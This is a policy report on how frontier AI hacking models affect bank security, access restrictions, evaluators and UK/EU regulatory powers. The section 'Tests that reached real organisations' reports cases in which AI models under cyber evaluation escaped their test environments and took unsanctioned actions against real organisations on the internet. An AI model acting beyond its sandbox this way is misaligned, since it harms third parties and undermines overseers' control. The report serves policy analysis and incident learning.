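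The ESRB also says investors might demand higher interest from EU banks, or take their business to another jurisdiction, if they came to believe those banks lacked defences available elsewhere. This could happen without any attack. The idea is speculative, and the June order is weak evidence for it because the order was brief and American customers also lost Fable 5.

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for measures to give the EU and all its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It warns that access for only some countries or types of institution would fragment the single market in finance. The June list, which names seven countries, is an example of such selective access. The EU cannot secure wider access alone, because its legal powers over developers that sell in Europe do not oblige the US government to issue an export licence.

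### What a national or European model would cost

A country that trained its own frontier model would not need anyone's permission to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis. This helps explain why an ally's assurances about access to AI may not be enough. The cost of independence could recur more often with AI, however, because a model can fall behind in months, while a navigation satellite works for years.

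They nevertheless conclude that training frontier models is unrealistic for nearly every country. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre almost $40 billion.

Their figures on growth also show why a single large payment would not be enough. The cost of the largest training runs has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. If ability depended only on spending and methods, the leading developer's effective effort would therefore grow about tenfold a year:

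3.5 × 2.8 ≈ 10.

A country that always spent a tenth as much as the leader would then be about a year behind. To keep that share, it would have to increase a $100 million budget to about $4.3 billion in three years. If the budget stayed at $100 million, better methods would still improve the country's models, but after three years the models would be more than two and a half years behind. The trend may not last, since the leader would by then be spending $43 billion on one model, and Woodward and Rogoyski see signs of a slowdown. Slower growth would make catching up cheaper, though still expensive.

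The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site, has now. Europe would also have to import the chips, so American export controls could still affect the project, though at an earlier stage. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and still had to accept American conditions, including limits on cooperation with China.

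A model built specifically for defence may be cheaper to develop and still useful. The ESRB presumes that a model trained deliberately to audit software could be better at it than the 2026 models, whose hacking ability was a by-product. A specialised European model, like the one Mistral is developing with BNP Paribas and other institutions, might therefore find many flaws without matching the best American models at everything else. This is still unproven, and American developers can specialise too.

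Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying more modest kinds of independence:

| What the country buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign service |
| Existing open-weight models adapted to local needs | Under $10 million per model | Developers neglecting a small market |
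| People and facilities to test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The last item may be the best value for a supervisor, because trained staff are useful with an American model, a European one or none at all. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise countries to negotiate with the United States for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Above all, they warn against diverting money to AI projects from basic security, where it almost certainly buys more protection today.

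### The security case for restriction

If the United States allowed every friendly bank and agency to use its best models, more people could misuse them, and a hostile intelligence service would have more places to steal access from. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the June order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. The ESRB's worst scenario begins with a hostile state obtaining a frontier model. Europeans therefore have an interest in some restrictions, even inconvenient ones.

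Bailey partly accepts this case. His July letter to Parliament described developers' restrictions as one barrier to attackers, though not a lasting one. That reasoning supports careful customer checks by developers, but it does not justify a government cutting off allied central banks, which are among the customers least likely to use a model to attack banks.

Nationality is also a poor basis for restricting access. The June order would have barred a German security engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco but not an American criminal. Checking a user's identity, purpose and security takes longer, but it excludes more of the people who should be kept out. The department moved partly in this direction on 26 June, when it exempted trusted partners and their foreign employees.

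The strongest reason for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Organisations in the programme can repair their software before attackers have a similar model, but those outside it lose that time. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, as the Bank of England suggested in July, ENISA had between one and five months left before anyone could download a comparable model. If a European bank had received Mythos 5 on the same day as ENISA and needed three months to search and repair its code, it would have finished in time only if open-weight models were at least six months behind.

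### The effect of open-weight models

Open-weight models could make both access restrictions and national models less important. A restriction achieves little once attackers can download a model of similar ability, and a country has less reason to train its own model if it can run someone else's on its own computers. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the controls.

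Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and reached the end in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest reached the end six or seven times in ten.

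Kimi K3 was therefore only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and still behind the April version of Mythos Preview. The gap was wider on a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in about 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see what they could do, so an ordinary customer using those models would not have had the same advantage over Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In July, the open model may have been more useful to a criminal without access to Mythos 5, even though it was weaker.

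The restrictions still gave some protection in the summer, particularly against attackers who needed new exploits for well-defended software, but much less against those looking for careless mistakes in a poorly run network. Open-weight models have improved since, so restricting a model of April's standard probably protects even less now. However, each new restricted model opens a new gap with open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even a control that eventually fails can do real harm to the defenders it excludes for several months.

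An open-weight model is a useful fallback for defenders because nobody can withdraw a copy that a bank has already stored. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practising the switch. In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told the country's national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

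The stored copy is not enough by itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Many small banks would have to rent these from a cloud company, and a government could also order that company to stop renting them out. The copy will become outdated too, and China might not let its companies publish the next model.

American policy could also limit this fallback. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it at first, and both argued the opposite in Washington the same week.

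In October, American and European bank regulators were asking banks about their use of Chinese-built models, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). They have good reason to ask, since a bank may know little about how such a model was trained. But if a European bank gave up Chinese models to satisfy its supervisor and had no European model good enough to replace them, it would rely more heavily on the United States, which withdrew its models in June.

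## Wider access, testing on behalf of supervisors, and shared findings

Most countries cannot afford a frontier model of their own, but there are cheaper ways to widen access. More banks could get the restricted models, a public body could test them on behalf of supervisors, or banks that already have them could share what they find. A country can combine these policies.

| Policy | Who must act | What they must know first | What it could achieve | How it could fail |
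|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the users | The developer | Which organisations matter most and can keep access secure | Fast repairs to widely used software | It overlooks small or foreign firms |
| All relevant institutions get access | The developer, and any government that controls exports | Which institutions are relevant | More defenders and fairer competition | Someone misuses the model, or banks lack the staff to use it |
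| Access comes in tiers | The developer, or a public body that sets the criteria | How dangerous each version is and how secure each user is | More users at a lower risk per user | The criteria go out of date |
| A public evaluator tests for supervisors | A government, with the developer's cooperation | Which questions supervisors need answered | Evidence from someone who does not sell the model | The tests miss what matters to banks, or cause an incident |
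| Users share findings without the model | Banks with access, software makers and industry bodies | Which flaws are real and who runs the software | Protection for banks that never use the model | Firms hold back, or a warning leaks |

### What each new user adds

Every new user of a restricted model can find and repair flaws, but also gives thieves and dishonest employees another way to reach the model. Customers do not hold a copy of the model, so someone who broke into a bank would normally get only temporary use of it. The intruder might also find the bank's list of unrepaired flaws, which could be more valuable to a criminal than temporary use of the model.

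Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone misuse the model, and that such misuse does €2 billion of damage. The expected cost of adding a user is then

0.001 × €2 billion = €2 million a year.

A large bank that would avoid €10 million in losses by using the model should get it, but a small bank that would avoid €100,000 should not. A software supplier that could prevent €100,000 in losses at each of 300 small banks would prevent €30 million in total, so it should get the model before the large bank does.

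The answer also depends on what users can do with the model. If the developer records all use and blocks work on other people's systems, the chance of misuse might fall to 0.01% and the expected cost to €200,000. If users can only submit code and get back suggested repairs, the chance might be 0.001% and the expected cost €20,000, which would be low enough for the small bank to qualify.

The €2 billion must include only damage beyond what attackers could do with other tools. That amount shrinks as open-weight models improve, so a restriction that was right in April could stop being justified by December.

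Nobody has the records to estimate such small probabilities, so the thresholds are unreliable. The order of priority is more reliable, because it holds as long as the users are about equally risky.

### Leaving the choice to the developer

A developer can quickly choose who can use its model, without any new law. It also knows the model better than anyone else. But it may not know which obscure company processes most of a country's card payments, and the supervisor can easily tell it.

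Some of those excluded, including the head of Deutsche Bank, support restricting access. In his July letter to Parliament, Bailey called some restriction of access "an important component of managing the risks", though he also wanted more international cooperation.

A supervisor that wants its banks to have access to a model may have to persuade a foreign government as well as the developer. In April, Anthropic expected British banks to get Mythos Preview within a week. They were still waiting in late May, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says* (2026). Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that there seemed to be a political hold-up.

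Nagel's proposal to give all relevant institutions access would face the same obstacle. Supervisors could at least list the relevant institutions without testing the model, because they already know which banks and shared systems their economies depend on. They could start with suppliers and banks that write much of their own software.

### Tiered access

Anthropic and OpenAI already give different users different versions of their models, using criteria the companies set themselves. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies set the criteria instead.

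Their first tier is for learning, and anyone may use its deliberately limited models anonymously. The second is for research and development, and its checks on users become stricter as the models become more capable. The third contains the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use. The developer records what these organisations do and can cut off their access.

An evaluator would give each AI system a tier from 1 to 3 on four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four decides:

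T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A model that scores 2 for capability but 3 for independence therefore goes in the top tier. A developer cannot get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

This rule could be too cautious for finance. Toh and Jain put systems for operational use in high-consequence fields, including financial market operations, in the top tier. A simple tool that checks settlement software could then need the same vetting as Mythos, even though a criminal would gain little by stealing the tool. Small banks would have the most trouble with the paperwork.

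The tiers also classify AI systems, but the harder question for a supervisor is which banks should get the top tier. Toh and Jain suggest judging users by legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. A bank supervisor could help apply these criteria, since it already inspects banks' security, but it might be reluctant to vouch for a bank that could later let an intruder use the model.

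Part of Toh and Jain's proposal is a separate kind of access for auditors and for specialists who attack systems to test them. This would help supervisors directly, because a public evaluator could qualify without having software of its own to defend.

Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators to developers, who would be checking themselves, and to legal thresholds, which are slow and coarse. They concede that the science of evaluation is young, that restriction concentrates power and that some developers will publish their models anyway. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) also supports wider checks on customers' identities. Large companies like Microsoft can afford such checks more easily than smaller competitors.

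### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking ability affected organisations that were not involved in the tests. An OpenAI model hacked the technology company Hugging Face during a security test, according to The National (2026). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through another company's test environment. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

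TechSpot reports that Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that they involved six of those runs. That is a low rate, about one run in 23,500, but a developer that runs this many tests can still expect some to go wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two of the institute's challenges. He reports that the models were active between 25 and 28 July and that the institute later found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

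In this case the internet access was deliberate. OpenAI, whose models were also involved, says the institute wanted the models to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes the institute's decision from Anthropic's own accidental connection. The two sets of figures are therefore a poor guide to which organisation tested more safely.

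AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems within about an hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The activity had begun three days before the team noticed it. A central bank testing a model near its payment system could not accept such a delay.

The institute had an incident even though it had specialists and a security team. If 50 central banks set up their own tests, many would have less experience containing such models, and a mistake at any of them could connect a model to the outside world. This is a strong reason to have a few well-equipped evaluators test for everyone else.

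In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want organisations that test cyber-capable models to disconnect the models from the internet by default, at least at first. They also want an international body to develop safer ways of giving models more access and to record every containment failure. Organisations would have to report their failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

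Disconnecting a model makes a test safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An evaluator can recover some realism by putting common tools and copies of public websites inside the sealed network, but it cannot copy everything an attacker might look up. If the model fails to carry out an attack in such a test, that would be weaker evidence that it is harmless than if it had failed with internet access.

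### Bailey's lecture in Zurich

Bailey's lecture in Zurich on 9 November, "Central Bank independence in today's world", was mostly about other subjects, but he called for more extensive tests of AI models before and after their release. He also called for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of incidents, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

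Tests after release are useful because developers change their models and safeguards, and users discover ways around them.

Bailey said tests might show that people need more ways to intervene in AI systems. "AI will succeed as a tool of humans," he said. He thought public confidence depends on reliable human intervention, and that a loss of trust in AI could reduce the value of the companies investing in it. AI incidents therefore matter to a central bank even when they don't harm a bank.

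More reporting could reduce public trust at first by revealing more failures, but hiding failures would probably do more damage when they came out. Reports should also include failed attacks, like those during the institute's tests, because the next attempt might succeed.

Someone other than the developer also needs to investigate. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its test incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR may read test records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. This is much better than a company's summary of its own mistakes, although the investigation can be extended only if both METR and Anthropic agree.

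### How the British arrangement works

In the United Kingdom, the institute tests the models and the Bank of England works out what the results mean for finance. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the Bank does not run it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides intelligence on what attackers are doing.

The Bank then compares all this with what its supervisors know about individual firms. Unlike the institute, the Bank needs to know which payment services would fail if a certain supplier did, but it can rely on the institute to know how to run a dangerous model.

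Advice reaches firms through CMORG, which the Bank chairs jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In May CMORG brought together firms, financial authorities, the NCSC and the institute to discuss the new models. The NCSC then helped write CMORG's June guidance. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury tell firms to keep up with CMORG and NCSC publications. A small British lender that has never used the models can therefore follow advice from people who have discussed them with their testers.

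Bailey is the arrangement's most prominent supporter. In July he wrote that the country was "well placed" because of the institute and the NCSC (Bailey, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*). In the same letter he repeated the Bank's call for countries to coordinate tests of frontier models before wider deployment.

No public evidence yet shows that British banks have become safer as a result. The ECB gave its banks much the same advice without having Mythos, so regulators do not need a public evaluator to give such advice. An evaluator is more useful for deciding how fast a rehearsed attack should be, or whether to believe a developer's latest claims.

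The arrangement also depends on developers' cooperation. The Bank cannot learn from the institute's general tests which flaws a particular bank's software has.

### Whether other countries could copy it

A country that wanted its own version would need access to the models, people who can test them, a secure place to do it and a supervisor who can use the results. Many countries lack more than one of these. The National reported on 31 August that Bailey, writing before a meeting of finance ministers in North Carolina, said many jurisdictions did not have protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. Without one, it may be unclear who should receive an urgent warning from a developer.

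Countries could share an evaluator. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. If a test centre cost €30 million a year, 20 countries could each pay €1.5 million. Together they would also have more influence over a developer than any one of them alone, and they would need to contain the model in only one place.

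In the EU, ENISA could take this role, since it already has Mythos 5. It would need a reliable way to get results to the ECB and national supervisors. Members of a shared centre would also have to agree on who can see which findings. A government might not want 19 others to learn that its settlement system has an unrepaired flaw.

A shared evaluator could also mislead every supervisor that relies on it. If it missed a dangerous ability in a model, 20 supervisors would repeat the mistake, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Having a second evaluator repeat the most important tests would reduce this risk.

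A simpler option for a small country is to lend two or three specialists to an existing evaluator and receive confidential results in return. It could also ask the evaluator to include certain tasks in its tests, such as an attack on the ledger software most of the country's banks use.

The evaluator's own country would benefit too. Bailey told Parliament that differences in cyber capability between countries could have consequences beyond where an incident begins. He also wrote that a G7 group of cyber experts, which the Bank co-chairs with the US Treasury, planned to expand its work on AI quickly. The group could share test results, but only among its members unless they agreed to share them more widely. Microsoft also wants governments to align their tests, which would spare developers from repeating similar ones in every country.

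### What a test for finance would measure

The institute's shorter tests consist of 95 tasks in general skills such as cryptography and attacks on websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These tests were a sensible place to start because banks use much of the same technology as other companies, but a model that controls an office network has not necessarily reached the payment system.

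DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that a high score on an artificial test does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. The British government therefore also tried frontier models in its own cyber defence.

For finance, an evaluator could build a fictional bank inside a sealed network. The bank would have an old ledger, a connection to a simulated settlement system, backups, invented customers and a security team on duty. The evaluator could then measure the following:

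| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Can the model get from an office computer to the payment system? | Share of attempts that succeed while people defend the network |
| Can it change balances or payments without anyone noticing? | Hours until the bank's routine checks find the change |
| Does one successful attack make the next one easier? | Time needed to break into a second bank with the same supplier |
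| How quickly can the bank recover? | Hours until it can make urgent payments correctly |
| How much does the model help defenders? | Flaws a team repairs with the model, compared with public tools |

The time needed to attack a second bank may matter most for financial stability. Suppose a model needs 20 hours to break into the first bank. If every bank takes as long, attacking 20 banks one after another takes 400 hours, or more than two weeks. If the model can reuse most of its work and needs only one hour for each further bank, it takes

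20 + 19 × 1 = 39 hours.

A test on one bank would give the same result of 20 hours in both cases.

The comparison with public tools would help settle the argument about access. If a team repaired 60 serious flaws in a month with the restricted model and 50 with a public one, banks without access would be missing little, but if it repaired only 10 with the public one, Nagel's case would be much stronger.

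Such a test would be expensive, and suppliers would have to lend their software for it. The fictional bank would also be simpler than a real one, whose systems have decades of forgotten connections. The evaluator should keep the exact tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them. It should also repeat the test for each important new model.

### Sharing findings without sharing the model

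Banks exchanged warnings about cyberattacks long before Mythos. The best-known organisation for sharing them is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that the American financial industry set up in 1999. It now has members in many countries.

A member that notices an attack or a dangerous weakness can report it to the centre. Analysts there check the report, remove the member's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send a warning to others. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share the warning. Red is for named recipients only, amber is for the recipient's organisation and in some cases its clients, and green is for the wider community. Anyone may read a document marked clear, such as CMORG's June guidance.

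A flaw without a patch needs more careful handling. While the software's maker works on a repair, an industry body can advise banks to block outside access to the product without explaining how an attack would work. Even that advice hints to attackers where to look, so the body may first tell the suppliers and banks with the most customers at risk.

Firms have several reasons not to share everything they know. A bank that reports a weakness may fear a leak, a lawsuit or awkward questions from its supervisor. Its contracts with suppliers may require secrecy, and its lawyers may worry about regular exchanges with competitors. The bank also pays to write a useful report, while others get most of the benefit.

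Anonymous reports help with some of this. Supervisors can also help by promising that a voluntary warning will not in itself lead to a penalty. They should not promise to ignore negligence, because a bank could then escape punishment by reporting a flaw it had left open for years.

AI models can also produce more findings than anyone can read. A small bank with four technical staff would be worse off with 1,000 unchecked warnings than with ten good ones. Somebody has to remove false alarms and work out which products and versions have each flaw.

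The example of a large and a small bank in the discussion of competition illustrates how much early warnings could help. Without the model, the small bank had 17,250 days of exposure in a year. Of these, 6,300 came from 70 flaws in shared software and 10,950 from 30 flaws in its own code. If early warnings let it protect itself against each shared flaw within 10 days of discovery, its exposure from shared software would fall to 700 days, and its total would fall by about a third, to 11,650.

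This assumes that the bank can restrict the affected systems without stopping its own services, which will not always be possible. It also leaves the 30 flaws in the bank's own code unaddressed. Another company could search that code on the bank's behalf, for example a supplier, or Anthropic through its service that scans customers' code with Mythos 5. If the bank repaired those flaws within 60 days, they would account for 1,800 days of exposure, and the total would be 2,500.

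In July Bailey said the Bank would consider whether the industry needed to cooperate more on sharing information, protecting its systems and recovering from attacks. A joint service with one team of specialists and one secure connection to the model could check warnings and search code for hundreds of small banks. But it would hold a list of all those banks' unrepaired flaws, so it would need better security than any of them.

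## Legal powers over AI developers and technology suppliers

Voluntary testing and shared warnings work only while companies are willing to cooperate. A supervisor can order a bank to install a patch, but it usually cannot order the software's maker to write one, or make an AI developer reveal what a restricted model can do. Yet EU regulators' first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

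An authority's legal perimeter is the boundary between the firms and activities it has power over and everyone else.

| Who | Direct powers of financial authorities | Other public powers |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | Rules, inspections, orders and penalties | General law |
| A cloud company designated as critical | Oversight of its services to financial firms | General law on products and cybersecurity |
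| A smaller software supplier | Few; they rely mainly on the bank's contract with it | In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act |
| A specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic | None in practice so far | In the EU, the AI Act |
| Volunteers who maintain open-source code | None | Very few |

Financial regulators can have authority over only part of a company's business. British regulators oversee Google because so many financial firms rent its computers, but this gives them little say over how well its Gemini models can hack.

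### Critical third parties in the United Kingdom

A critical third party is an outside supplier that authorities have legal power to oversee directly because its failure could disrupt many financial firms. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

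The Bank of England began monitoring this risk in 2017, and Parliament passed the law in 2023. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until the first designations came into force on 13 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). Those designations covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026), but none of the nine companies is a specialist AI developer.

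The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can make rules for a designated company's services to financial firms. They can demand documents, appoint investigators, enter premises with a warrant and publicly criticise the company. They can also direct it to do or stop doing something.

The regulators' most severe power is to ban a supplier from serving financial firms, but they may use it only if they are satisfied that the ban would not itself threaten financial stability. A sudden ban on Amazon's cloud services would almost certainly fail that test, so the regulators are least able to use this power against the most important suppliers.

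The regulators also oversee only those of each company's services that are important to the whole financial system, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

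In his July letter to Parliament, Bailey also expressed concern about suppliers too small to be designated, some of which serve several industries. He hoped a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen industries that banks depend on, such as energy and telecoms.

### The EU's list under DORA

DORA, the EU law that governs how banks manage technology risk, also lets regulators directly oversee critical technology suppliers. Three EU financial regulators choose these suppliers together. On 18 November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the list also includes data centres, network companies and makers of specialised financial technology.

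The regulators started with the registers in which banks record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA's four criteria for designating a supplier as critical are how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

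The overseers can demand information from a supplier and inspect its offices. If the supplier refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

The overseers' recommendations are not binding. A supplier that rejects one must explain why, and the overseers can publish the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using the service, but this would often hurt the banks more than the supplier.

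Oversight of critical technology suppliers began in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two per supplier, although national authorities lend staff to the inspection teams.

Regulators also have difficulty overseeing suppliers based abroad. Banks may keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation, but the engineers who decide when to release a patch may still work in Seattle. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators would have over American cloud providers. In January, British and EU regulators signed a memorandum on coordinating their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate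 With EU*, 2026). This should help, because the largest companies are on both the British and EU lists of critical suppliers, but it gives neither side new powers in the United States.

### Whether an AI developer could qualify

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee also wrote to six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about their role in finance (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance*). Pinsent Masons reports that the Bank of England and the FCA had told the committee that the Treasury could designate certain AI providers.

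The British test does not exclude AI developers. A developer that sells a model to banks provides a service, and the Treasury would have to judge what would happen if that service stopped. Payments continued when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 18 days in June, but this is weak evidence that losing a model would do little harm, since Fable 5 was only three days old and banks had hardly begun to rely on it. If dozens of banks used one model to detect fraud or review security alarms every night, and could not replace it quickly, there would be a strong case for treating its developer as critical.

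The test fits the danger from Mythos much less well. A bank that has never used the model may fear that an attacker will use it to break in. The harm would come from the model working very well for the attacker, not from a failure in a service to banks. DORA has the same gap, because a bank that does not use a model has no related contract to record in its register.

It is unclear whether British regulators could designate a developer because of its bank customers and then act to protect everyone else. They can make rules only in connection with services to financial firms, but the wording of their power to give directions has no such limit. A regulator may direct a designated company to "do anything specified in the direction" if this seems necessary for one of the regulator's objectives, which for the Bank of England is financial stability. On a broad reading, the Bank could tell a designated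 developer to block a certain kind of attack. A court might well read the power more narrowly, since the regime is about services to the financial sector.

Regulators have even less power over a developer that only publishes open-weight models. A bank that runs its own copy of Kimi K3 may receive no continuing service from the model's developer, Moonshot, and an attacker with a copy does not need that service either.

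Designation is also slow. HM Treasury expects each case to take about six months, usually including three months for the company to respond (*Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation*, 2024). A case opened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have ended in October, and by then two newer generations of OpenAI's models were in use. But the Treasury designates companies, not models, so a designation would still apply to the developer's later models.

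### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act covers some of what the financial laws miss. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced abilities, including harm to public security or society as a whole. The harm counts even if the people affected are not the developer's customers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

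The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion is about €1.1 billion, six times the most it could owe under DORA for withholding information.

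The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models could be the one that matters most to financial authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent, whereas the Commission can demand access to a model, and to its source code if necessary. The Commission can also appoint outside experts. If a central bank supplied one of these experts, an evaluation could include an attack on a simulated payment system.

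But the Act gives the ECB no general right to see the results of the Commission's evaluations, and its confidentiality rules protect developers' trade secrets. The Commission and the ECB would have to agree in advance on what to share and how quickly.

A restricted release may also make it less clear whether the duties apply, because they cover models on the EU market. The Act does not require a sale to the public, so supplying a model commercially to a few European companies probably counts. If a developer offered a model only to American organisations, the Commission would have a much weaker case, even if someone later stole the model and used it against a bank in Milan.

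The EU's three financial regulators consider DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation for managing these risks, according to Linklaters (2026). The Commission and ENISA planned to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how developers can give EU organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence. The blueprint would be guidance, so it would not oblige developers to provide access.

### The research exemption and the possible investigations

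The first major use of these powers may concern the summer's security tests, in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

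Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Its drafters wanted to let researchers experiment without first filling in forms, and a test in a sealed network is a good example of what they had in mind.

One reply is that the exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, so it is much harder to invoke for a test of a model that customers already use. Another is that the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if all development activity were exempt.

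The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. A court could rule either way on whether this exception applies to a model that reached the internet by accident, through a misconfiguration. If it does apply, the companies cannot rely on the exemption.

The outcome matters for banks because developers test their most capable models before anyone else can use them. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission may have no power over a model when the fewest outsiders understand it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) identifies a similar gap for tools that a developer builds only for its own use, which are largely outside any formal regime.

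### Slow patches and the Cyber Resilience Act

Powers over AI developers do not address flaws already in banks' software, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the manufacturers of that software. It requires them to design digital products securely and to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, and will apply in full from December 2027.

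The Act's reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The reports go to national cyber agencies and ENISA, so a bank supervisor may still hear about the flaw second-hand.

The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" but sets no specific deadline. A deadline would be easier to enforce, but it could push manufacturers to release patches they had barely tested.

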